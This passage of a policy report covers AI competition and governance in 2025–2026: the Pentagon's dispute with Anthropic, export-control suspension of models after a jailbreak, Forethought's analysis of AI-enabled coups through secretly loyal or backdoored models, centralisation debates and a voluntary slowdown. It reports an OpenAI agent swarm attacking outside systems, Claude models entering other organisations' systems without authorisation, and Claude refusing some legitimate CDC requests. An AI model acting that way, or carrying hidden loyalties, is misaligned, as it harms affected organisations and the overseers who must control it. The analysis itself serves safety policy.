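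Provinces and cities compete as well, since local officials want new industries and the tax revenue they bring. They backed hundreds of data centres in 2023 and 2024. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that many were largely idle, citing Chinese press estimates that up to 80 per cent of the new computing capacity was unused. Much of it was in the wrong place or used the wrong chips for what companies needed by then, so the duplicated projects probably slowed China's leading companies more than they helped them.

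China's central government objected to the waste. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The next month an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, warned against disorderly competition in AI and urged provinces to build on their own strengths. But the government was also promoting AI throughout the economy, so local officials had reason to feel encouraged as well as warned.

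China does bind its competing companies to one common rule. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The assessment mostly covers political and other forbidden content and doesn't limit how fast a company may develop a more capable model.

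## Government bodies and leaders competing to control AI

The strongest AI models belong to private companies, so a government body that wants one must buy it, borrow it or use legal powers to control it. In the United States in 2025 and 2026, officials fought mostly over those legal powers and the terms of purchase. Some researchers expect a harsher contest later, in which a leader or a general uses AI to seize the government.

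### Factions around the White House

President Trump's supporters disagreed about how much to regulate AI companies. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wanted few rules. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, distrusted the companies, and many Republican state officials wanted to keep their own laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Sacks's side did better in December, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

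In 2026 new models became much better at finding software weaknesses, which strengthened the case for government checks. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* mentions months of reported debate in the administration between those worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and those reluctant to burden the industry. The two groups were disputing policy, not racing each other to obtain a model, though the outcome affected how fast the AI companies could move.

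### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on how Claude could be used and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

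The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of what happened next. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered his staff to put the clause into every AI contract. In the same memo, according to the University of Oxford, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". On 24 February he told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry, to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

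More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation, the first for an American company (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI announced a deal for classified systems within hours and, according to Semafor, urged its competitors to follow. The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026) quotes Altman calling the designation an "extremely scary precedent". He said OpenAI's contract prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and he asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms. According to Reason (2026), Jeremy Lewin, an American official, wrote about an hour later that the contract rested on "all lawful use", which xAI had also accepted. If Lewin was right, OpenAI's prohibitions may add little to what the law already forbids. OpenAI maintained in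 Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* that its deal had more safeguards than Anthropic's.

AI suppliers were competing for the Pentagon's business, and Hegseth used this as leverage, telling Anthropic that his many other vendors had never raised its concerns. But the Pentagon already had Claude, and its dispute with Anthropic was about policy, because it wanted to decide alone how to use the model. Just after the designation, the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic, writing "we are very close here". By August the government was discussing sensitive uses of Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. Hegseth's memo does show a race for capability, but the race he had in mind was with China.

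In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, however, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

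The facts before Lin only partly support that fear. Anthropic's terms were contractual, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. However, a model can refuse a request because of its training. The commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. Law360 reports that Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider (*Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thought in November that the full court probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

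### Early access and the withdrawal of two models

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that Trump signed on 2 June, called for a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under it, developers could give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. It divides the work among several bodies:

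| Body | Part in the order |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Its director decides which models the framework covers |
| Treasury | Helps design the framework and sets up a clearinghouse for software weaknesses |
| Homeland Security's cyber agency | Helps design the framework and protects civilian government systems |
| Commerce Department | Gives advice through its standards institute |

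Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft of the order in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes. The earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, and it did not require anyone to consult the secretary of commerce. These changes look like the result of bargaining over the mandate between government and industry, and perhaps between departments.

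The order is the closest of these episodes to a race for capability. The NSA spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, so early access to a model that is good at hacking could help with both. But the order puts the agencies into one process and gives none of them exclusive use of a model. There is no public evidence that they raced each other for access.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power than its advisory role under the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company had to disable both models for everyone.

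Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It objected that the technique had revealed only minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the directive, so outsiders could not check its reasons. Commerce lifted the ban on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and access returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had ensured "alignment" with American interests.

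On this evidence, the withdrawal arose from a dispute over how safe a model must be before the public may use it. Nothing suggests that Commerce wanted the models for itself. The ban kept Anthropic's best products off the market for almost three weeks while its competitors kept selling theirs, so it could not give the industry as a whole much extra time for safety work.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

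Anthropic could take its disputes to court because everyone involved still depended on the law and on people willing to follow it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a leader might escape that dependence. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses advanced AI in place of human supporters. The argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

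In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how ordinary coups depend on what soldiers expect of each other. Few soldiers want to fight their own colleagues, so most try to join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters capture radio stations and government buildings to persuade the rest of the army that they have already won. A tenth of an army can succeed this way even if most of the other soldiers would prefer the old government, because none of them knows what the others will do.

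Plotters still need that first tenth, and afterwards they need officials and workers to keep the country running. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how AI could supply both:

1. **A loyal workforce.** A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. A president could argue that military robots should naturally follow the commander-in-chief, and a crisis could cut short any debate about unlawful orders. The new workforce would not refuse or leak as people sometimes do.
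2. **Secret loyalties.** The head of an AI company has its AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models pass it on to their successors, until some of them run government offices or weapons. Researchers have already trained simple models to hide a goal until a particular signal appears.
3. **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the most capable systems for themselves. Rising costs or faster AI research could reduce the number of leading developers, and security rules could then restrict a dangerous model to a handful of executives or officials. They could use it to plan a takeover, break into military systems or design new weapons.
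4. **Combination.** Each of these makes the others easier. A company head with an obedient AI workforce needs no human accomplices to insert a secret loyalty, and one with exclusive access can hide it from auditors who have weaker tools.

Davidson thinks a president might need only the first of these. The plan would be too obvious to require a brilliant AI adviser, and the president could pursue it openly. The president could insist on obedient robots, defeat the objectors politically, and later ignore the courts.

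Research that makes AI follow instructions reliably would not prevent the coup, which depends on such AI. Unreliable AI would not necessarily prevent it either, because a leader who wrongly believed that the robots were obedient might still use them to seize power and later lose it to them.

### Why a faction might move first

Forethought focuses on people who want power, but its report also includes a fictional project head who acts out of fear. He expects Pentagon officials to turn his technology into a weapon, so he makes every new system secretly loyal to himself. Davidson agreed in the interview that a head of state might want to prevent a coup by a company, though he did not consider this the main motive.

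A simple example shows how much fear could matter. Suppose two factions share power under a constitution. Each values this arrangement at 80, lasting control for itself at 100, and either its rival's lasting control or its own failed coup at 0. Any coup attempt succeeds with probability *p*. A faction that waits thinks its rival will attempt a coup with probability *q*.

Moving first is worth 100*p*. Waiting is worth 80 unless the rival tries and succeeds, so its expected value is 80(1 − *pq*). Moving first is better when *q* is greater than 1/*p* − 1.25.

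| Chance that a coup succeeds | Value of moving first | A faction moves if it puts the chance of a rival's attempt above |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | Never |
| 50% | 50 | 75% |
| 60% | 60 | 42% |
| 75% | 75 | 8% |

When a strike has a 60 per cent chance of success, a faction that trusts its rival prefers to wait, because waiting is worth 80 and striking is worth 60. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival will strike, the value of waiting falls to 56, and it strikes. When the chance of success is 75 per cent, even a small suspicion of the rival is enough to make it strike. AI that made coups more likely to succeed would therefore make factions much more sensitive to rumours about each other.

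A faction does not have to be ambitious to try to seize control. Suppose it values its own lasting control at only 70, less than it values sharing power. With a 75 per cent chance of success, it will still make an attempt if it thinks the chance of a rival doing so is above about 46 per cent.

The two factions would both gain from promising restraint, but neither has much reason to believe the other. A faction planning a coup would make the same promise, and its preparations might consist of a few changes to a model's training, which are easier to hide than tank movements. Once one side has lasting control, nobody can hold it to its earlier promises. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this a commitment problem and shows that it can lead to war even when both sides would prefer a settlement.

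The numbers are invented, and each faction in the example makes a single choice. Real factions can bargain, watch each other and appeal to courts, and these actions may reveal a plot or change what the other side expects.

### What happens when rulers divide their armed forces

Many rulers have tried to prevent coups by counterbalancing, which means setting up a presidential guard, armed police force or militia outside the army's command. In the example, a counterweight should reduce *p*, because plotters must defeat or persuade a second force. But it also gives the army a reason to act before the new force becomes strong.

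In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin used data on security forces in 110 countries over about fifty years and found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the army with rival forces. However, creating a new rival force could provoke the army into attempting a coup, and the presence of armed rivals made it more likely that a failed or disputed coup would turn into a civil war. In Ghana, for instance, President Kwame Nkrumah built up a separate guard regiment in the 1960s. Army officers resented its better pay and equipment, and this was one of their grievances when they overthrew him in 1966.

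Sudan shows how badly counterbalancing can go. Omar al-Bashir, its ruler for three decades, created the Rapid Support Forces in 2013 from militias that had fought for him in Darfur, and used them partly as protection against the army. But in 2019 the two forces removed him together, and in 2021 they overthrew the civilian-led government that followed.

A political agreement in December 2022 required the Rapid Support Forces to merge into the army. The army wanted the merger done within about two years, while the militia's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, wanted to take ten. Dagalo would have depended on the army's goodwill after a merger, and the army would have faced an independent force for a decade under his timetable. Fighting broke out in Khartoum on 15 April 2023, and the war drove more than ten million people from their homes.

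The fighting in Sudan looks much like a commitment problem, but it is an imperfect test of moving first. Each side accused the other of attacking first, and the two commanders were also fighting over money and foreign support. Whoever moved first did not win quickly. That should discourage a clear-thinking faction from doing the same, though each side in Sudan may have expected to win within days.

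Russia had a similar crisis two months later. Its defence ministry ordered private fighters to sign contracts with the ministry by 1 July 2023. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group, refused, and his men marched towards Moscow a week before the deadline. In both countries, the crisis came when one armed faction was about to lose its independence. A government that plans to take control of a company's AI, or to merge rival AI units, could create a similar deadline.

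The comparison with AI has limits. Soldiers in a second army can see the first one and may refuse to shoot at it. Two AI systems might share a fault, or obey the same person, without anyone knowing.

### How strong the argument is

The law is one obstacle to such a coup. Davidson thinks the American constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the armed forces, but its framers did not foresee a robot army, so he isn't confident that it would forbid one that obeyed the president. Courts also take time. Lin ruled for Anthropic six months after Trump's ban, and the appeals court then partly undercut the ruling. The ruling still shows that an American court will sometimes reject a national security claim, and a would-be autocrat would have to take that into account.

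So far no company has a long lead, and a capability that many people have cannot give one faction a decisive advantage. This is probably the strongest reason to think a coup through exclusive access is not close. Forethought replies that developers use their models internally for months before release. Those months would matter more if AI research sped up, and outsiders might not know how capable the internal models were.

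The most basic objection is that power depends on human cooperation. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because discontent was so widespread. He also thinks American soldiers are very loyal to the constitution and expect the same of each other. As far as he knows, arms manufacturers have never used their weapons to take over a country, partly because they would need soldiers to operate them and partly because several companies would have to conspire.

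This objection is a good one for now, because no country has robots that could replace most of its soldiers, police and power-station workers. But plotters would not need to replace everyone to carry out a coup. Davidson estimates that it could be enough if a tenth of military AI systems were secretly loyal to them, as long as the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

### Safeguards

Forethought's main proposals address each source of danger, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has already tested one of them.

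| Safeguard | How it would help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on lawful use | AI refuses illegal orders, and no one person commands most military systems | Somebody must decide what is lawful in a crisis |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Outside experts examine a model, its training data and its code | A model may be better at hiding a loyalty than auditors are at finding it |
| Several suppliers | One company's hidden loyalty cannot control the whole army | Different weapons may still rely on one company's AI |
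| Shared access | Legislators, auditors and many employees can use or monitor the strongest systems | Wider access makes theft and misuse more likely |

A rule that AI must follow the law could work in the opposite way to the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause, though the two sound similar. Under the clause, the government judges what is lawful and the model obeys. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want the model itself to refuse a clearly illegal order, even when a commander insists that it is legal. The appeals court majority worried about this kind of system because it might stop working during an operation. Both concerns are reasonable, since a military could lose a battle if its weapons refuse orders too readily, but weapons that never refuse would remove one of the oldest checks on a coup.

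The dispute also weakens one of Forethought's reasons for optimism, which is that limits in contracts should be hard to remove because governments cannot change the terms alone. The Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could demand new ones, punish the company for refusing and sign with a competitor the same day. Having several suppliers protects against one disloyal company, but it also lets a government choose the supplier that sets the fewest conditions. If the law required every supplier to include the same limits, the government could not avoid them by switching suppliers, though it could still try to change the law.

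Auditors need deep access, including to the code that generated the training data, because a few lines of it could give a model a hidden loyalty. Forethought also recommends splitting development among separate teams and taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so that anyone can check for later changes. These measures must also apply to senior executives, who are best placed to evade them.

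Access to AI can be shared selectively. Forethought would share planning and strategy tools widely, give hacking tools first to people who protect important systems, and keep weapons design under the control of several government bodies. Anthropic similarly gave an early version of Mythos to selected companies, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their software before attackers had comparable tools. However, Anthropic chose the recipients itself, and Forethought wants more people involved in such decisions. Forethought also warns against combining AI development in one project unless other risks make that necessary.

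### Whether warnings make matters worse

Public warnings about AI-enabled coups could encourage the behaviour they describe. In the numerical example, a coup has a 60 per cent chance of success, and both factions wait when each puts the chance of a rival's attempt at 30 per cent. If alarming reports raise that estimate to 50 per cent, both prefer to attempt a coup, although nobody's intentions have changed. A president might then ask for loyal AI systems as protection against the companies, and a general might respond by asking for systems loyal to the army as protection against the president.

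There is no direct evidence that this has happened with AI. Fears of a German bomb and a missile gap show that exaggerated threats can drive weapons programmes. But secrecy is dangerous too, because legislators will not fund audits to guard against a threat they have never heard of, and a leader who wants to seize power may think of the idea without help.

The effect probably depends on what people are told to do about the danger. If the same reports led to safeguards that cut a coup's chance of success from 60 to 50 per cent, a faction would attempt one only if it thought a rival was more than 75 per cent likely to try. Both factions would then keep waiting, despite being more afraid. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar favour such safeguards and hope to establish them early, while no leader knows who will be able to seize power and all have a reason to want protection. If each faction were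 only advised to build its own loyal AI, both fear and the chance of a successful coup would rise.

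## The proposal for a single national project

One way to end a race between companies is to merge them. Centralisation means replacing several AI projects in a country or alliance with one. Google did this on a small scale when it merged Brain and DeepMind, and the US Army brought most American atomic bomb research into a single project in 1942.

A national merger could take several forms. In a government project, a public agency would own the computers, direct the researchers and decide how to use the finished system. In a public-private consortium, companies would pool their chips and staff under government supervision but keep their own shareholders. Companies could also merge on their own if competition law allowed it. Even looser cooperation already carries a legal risk under that law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have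 sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down.

The last form centralises only the most expensive step. One body trains and safety-tests base models, the general models that developers then train further for particular uses. Several private companies compete to adapt the models and sell the results. Forethought suggests this arrangement to limit a single project's power, because the central body would have no products to sell. But much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which takes place after the base model is finished. The companies could keep racing at that stage if they ran it themselves, while giving it to the central body would leave them less to compete over and give the body more power.

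Company leaders are discussing such ideas too. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October 2026 that Sam Altman had outlined three proposals to OpenAI's staff. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), one was an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, and another was a merger of the main laboratories, which Altman called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis. In the third, one company would get far enough ahead to stop everyone else. Altman preferred the inspectorate and rejected the third proposal, but said OpenAI could not give up its competitive advantage while waiting for all its competitors to agree.

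### Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

The best-known official proposal came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission is well respected in Washington, according to Hyperdimensional's *Questions unasked and unanswered*, so AI policy researchers took notice.

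The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, according to *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. Despite the proposal's name, it did not call for merging any companies. The commission also asked for AI to have a high priority in defence supply, according to The Washington Times (2024). Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, reports that it stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy.

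Unlike Groves's wartime teams, the companies would have no common manager. They would get public money and keep competing, so the plan might speed up the domestic race. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, whether extra money makes development safer or more dangerous depends on the number of firms. Critics also noted that the commission's recommendations did not mention AI safety or alignment.

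The USCC has since warned, in *Two Loops* (2026), that China could use open models to collect valuable data from its factories, and so build advantages that depend less and less on the most advanced chips. If so, winning a sprint to AGI would not settle the contest.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who wrote *Situational Awareness*, makes a fuller case for a national project. He expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work) to decide wars. He doubts that start-ups can keep its secrets from Chinese spies, and he thinks an elected government's chain of command should control it rather than a company's chief executive. He also argues that a project with a secure lead could use some of that time to work on safety.

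*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also counts Dario Amodei among the advocates, because he wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". However, democracies could pursue that aim together without merging their AI companies. By 2026, Amodei was calling for slower AI development.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A company could also end its part in a race by joining a rival. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

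A believable promise like this could make the leader more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a lead of 0.2 could choose complete safety if the second team's willingness to help showed that its enmity was 0.2 rather than 0.5.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in April 2026 and left the promise out, as Euronews (2026) reported. It said instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. In June, OpenAI (2026) described the five principles as the guide to its work, but the Charter, including the promise, was still on its website. Altman had also committed to being open about when and why the company's principles change. However, his remarks in October suggest that nobody should rely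 on the promise.

Even a company that meant to keep the promise would find it hard to know when it applied:

- OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. People can disagree for years about whether a system is close to that.
- The other project must be ahead. If a rival has a 60 per cent chance of success within two years and OpenAI has 65, the rival meets the numerical test, but OpenAI can still expect to get there first.
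- OpenAI decides which rivals have good values. The likeliest candidate is Anthropic, and Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) describes a rivalry so intense that the AI boom might have come later without it.

The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, because it says safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A company that succeeds in this will seldom be far enough behind a rival to step aside. The rival would also have to accept the help. When OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic in 2023, the talks collapsed within days.

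### Whether one project would be safer

Writing for Forethought in December 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared a single Western project with several. To give the several projects a fair chance, they assumed that a government could regulate them.

They expect a merger to reduce racing between companies, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could slow the companies without a merger. Some competition also encourages safety. The benefit of merging therefore depends on how bad the race would be under reasonably good rules.

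The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining American compute could lengthen the American lead and so reduce the need to hurry later. On the AI Futures Project's 2025 figures, merging just Google and OpenAI would have put 20 to 25 per cent of the world's advanced compute into one project. But China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Politicians who had created the project to beat China would also find it harder to pause when a pause would be most useful.

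Security against theft is the best argument for merging. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's strongest protections. Suppose spies have a 50 per cent chance of stealing a model from a single project. If three projects had independent defences and the spies had to divide their effort, their chance against each might fall to 33 per cent, but they would still have about a 70 per cent chance of stealing at least one model.

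However, a single project would be a more tempting target, and China might start attacking it earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could secure several companies, or require them to secure themselves. They expect a merger to protect models better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying.

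Their main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. With no competitor, it would have less reason to sell its best systems cheaply, or at all, and fewer outside experts could recognise and expose its misconduct. It would probably also be closer to the government, because a president with limited time can supervise one project much more closely than five. That would put the strongest AI and the state under the same control, making a coup easier.

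A well-designed project could have legal limits on its activities and a duty to share its models, but the limits would restrain it only while someone was still strong enough to enforce them. Companies face the additional pressure of losing customers to competitors if they serve them badly. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would reliably restrain a project after it became very powerful. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay, expresses the same fear through a comparison with Tolkien's ring of power. Altman has used the same image, saying he wants "no one to have the ring", according to Euronews, though he also has a commercial reason to oppose a project that would absorb his company.

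| | Several regulated projects | One project |
|---|---|---|
| Racing at home | Continues, but rules can limit it | Mostly ends, though teams may still compete |
| Race with China | Chips stay divided, so the lead may be shorter | Lead may grow, unless China responds or the project is slow |
| Theft | More targets, and the weakest may fall first | Stronger defences, but a bigger prize |
| Power | Rivals can expose and replace one another | Depends on legal limits that a powerful project might ignore |
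| Access to AI | Companies compete to sell it | The project or the government decides |
| Errors | Another team may find them | One mistake can spread through the whole programme |

Hadshar and Davidson conclude tentatively that centralisation would probably do more harm than good. They are much more confident that nobody should be sure it would be good. They also think that how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

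They say they could be wrong if regulation fails, if China does not speed up, or if only a single project can achieve good enough security. Since 2024, competition has helped to weaken some companies' safety commitments, which gives some support to the worry about regulation. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many of their colleagues do, and a reader with a higher estimate would worry more about accidents and less about power. In a later exchange with readers, one author had become more worried about racing and thought that two projects were probably better than one or six. Two is often the worst number in Polborn's model, but that model leaves out the danger of a monopoly.

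High training costs reduce the number of AI developers, but they need not reduce it to one. Some people support a well-designed merger now because they think these costs will eventually leave only one developer anyway. But if a model costs $10 billion to train and the market for such models is worth $25 billion, two companies that share the market equally can each make a profit, though a third would lose money. A government that wants to be involved for national security reasons can also use contracts, as it does with aircraft makers.

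### A single project might be slow

Readers of the note questioned whether combining compute would speed up the work at all. Progress also depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and when to give up on an idea. A badly run organisation with ten times the budget can achieve less than a well-run one. A merged project would depend on a single management, whereas competition between several companies allows the best managed one to pull ahead.

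One reader gave the example of nuclear fusion research. He said that supporters of the tokamak, a large and expensive reactor design, won most of the government's money for decades, while alternatives that might have worked better went unfunded. Another replied that fusion had been waiting for better magnets and electronics, and that the difficulty of the problem had caused the centralisation. The example shows how a merger could slow research, but it doesn't prove that centralisation slowed fusion, because fusion's slow progress has many other possible causes.

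Readers also disagreed about whether slowness would be bad. If capability advances too fast for safety research, a slow project might give researchers the time they need. One author replied that bureaucracy slows everything, including safety work, and that the project would need competent managers during its most dangerous period. Even so, critics cannot fairly treat slowness only as a drawback. Slowness matters most if a foreign rival is close behind.

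### The argument that a national race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that make a national race for superintelligence seem necessary: the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and know this. They argue that if both are true, the race is too dangerous to enter, for three reasons.

The first danger is war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. China might not attack if it did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. If China held off because it thought it could win, the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. Successful Chinese spying would erase the American lead, but preventing it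 would make an attack more attractive. Concentrating the work in a few secure places would also make it easier to destroy.

The second danger is losing control of the system, which would be catastrophic if the AI could overpower the world's armies. To gain such an advantage before rivals caught up, the AI would also have to improve extremely fast, leaving researchers little time to adapt their safety methods. A race would tempt them to spend even less time on safety than they had.

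The third danger is domestic, because a system that can defeat every foreign army gives whoever controls it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, the same advantage over everyone else in their own country. The project would also have developed the system quickly and secretly, without public debate about who should control it. Katzke and Futerman think the American government might therefore destroy the kind of democracy that advocates want it to protect by winning the race.

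They conclude that each state would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their illustration, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, about 11 per cent, and imperfect inspections could easily give a state that much confidence.

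The result depends on how much a state values winning alone. If that were worth 12 instead of 2, each state would do better by racing, regardless of what the other did. Advocates of a national project seem to value victory that highly, because they expect to keep control of the system and use it well. So the disagreement is mostly about the three dangers, and comparing payoffs cannot settle it.

The argument applies equally to a government that urges several separate companies to race instead of merging them, and it has less force against a project that a government creates to slow AI development. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race for superintelligence from an effort to keep a general lead in technology. They also admit that inspections would become harder if developers could train a superintelligence across many smaller sites.

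### When merging would reduce the total risk

Another argument for merging the projects applies even if none of them would rush. If each project has its own chance of causing a disaster, having more projects raises the overall risk. The opposing worry is that a single project would make it easier for a small group to seize power.

Suppose a merged project has the same chance of a catastrophic accident as one of the three projects it replaces. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the chance that somebody uses AI to seize power is 4 per cent with three projects and 10 per cent with one, and that the two risks are independent.

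| Chance of an accident at each project | Total risk, three projects | Total risk, one project | Merging helps if the one project's chance of a power seizure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, independent | 17.7% | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| 5%, all share the same fault | 8.8% | 14.5% | 4% |
| 2% because of regulation, independent | 9.6% | 11.8% | 7.8% |

Merging helps in the first row. In the second, all three projects succeed or fail together, so merging prevents no accidents and increases the danger of a seizure. Real companies probably fall between these two cases, since they hire from the same group of researchers and use similar methods. In the third row, regulation has already removed most of the risk that merging was meant to remove.

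The example leaves out the benefit that supporters of a merger most want, which is a lower risk of accidents once domestic racing ends. If the merged project's chance of an accident fell from 5 per cent to 2, its total risk would be 11.8 per cent, well below the 17.7 per cent for three unregulated projects. A faster Chinese programme could cancel that gain. The example also leaves out the possibility that one careful company finds a way to make AI safe and shares it, or that its well-behaved systems help to contain another company's dangerous ones.

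In Gan's model, a single company is exactly as willing to wait as three companies under a common rule. So if speed is the only problem, an enforceable rule can slow development as well as a merger can, without putting every model under one management. The case for merging has to rest on something a regulator could not do, such as protect several companies from theft or detect secret progress inside them.

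A government that regulates the companies first can still merge them if the rules fail, but one that merges them first may be unable to break up the project later, because the project could by then be powerful enough to refuse.

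## The voluntary slowdown of 2026

An AI company can slow down without a merger or a law by training its next model later. During 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies said publicly that development should go more slowly, and in September six companies signed a safety agreement at the White House. They promised audits and oversight, but none promised to keep to a particular speed.

### From Davos to the September essay

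In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each said he would prefer a slower pace if competitors slowed down too. That condition made the statement easy to make, because neither man could make his competitors agree. In July, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei later used that phrase in the title of an essay.

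That summer OpenAI's swarm of agents attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) also mentions an Anthropic researcher who resigned, warning of the threat to humanity, shortly before industry leaders began calling for a slowdown. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Hassabis endorsed a slower pace the same day.

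Amodei was worried partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also thought the OpenAI incident could have been far worse. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might take over the whole internet by hijacking other people's computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is his own judgement, and the real incident hurt nobody. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also disclosed four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta had disclosed a testing incident.

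By pacing, Amodei does not mean stopping. Companies would go on training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

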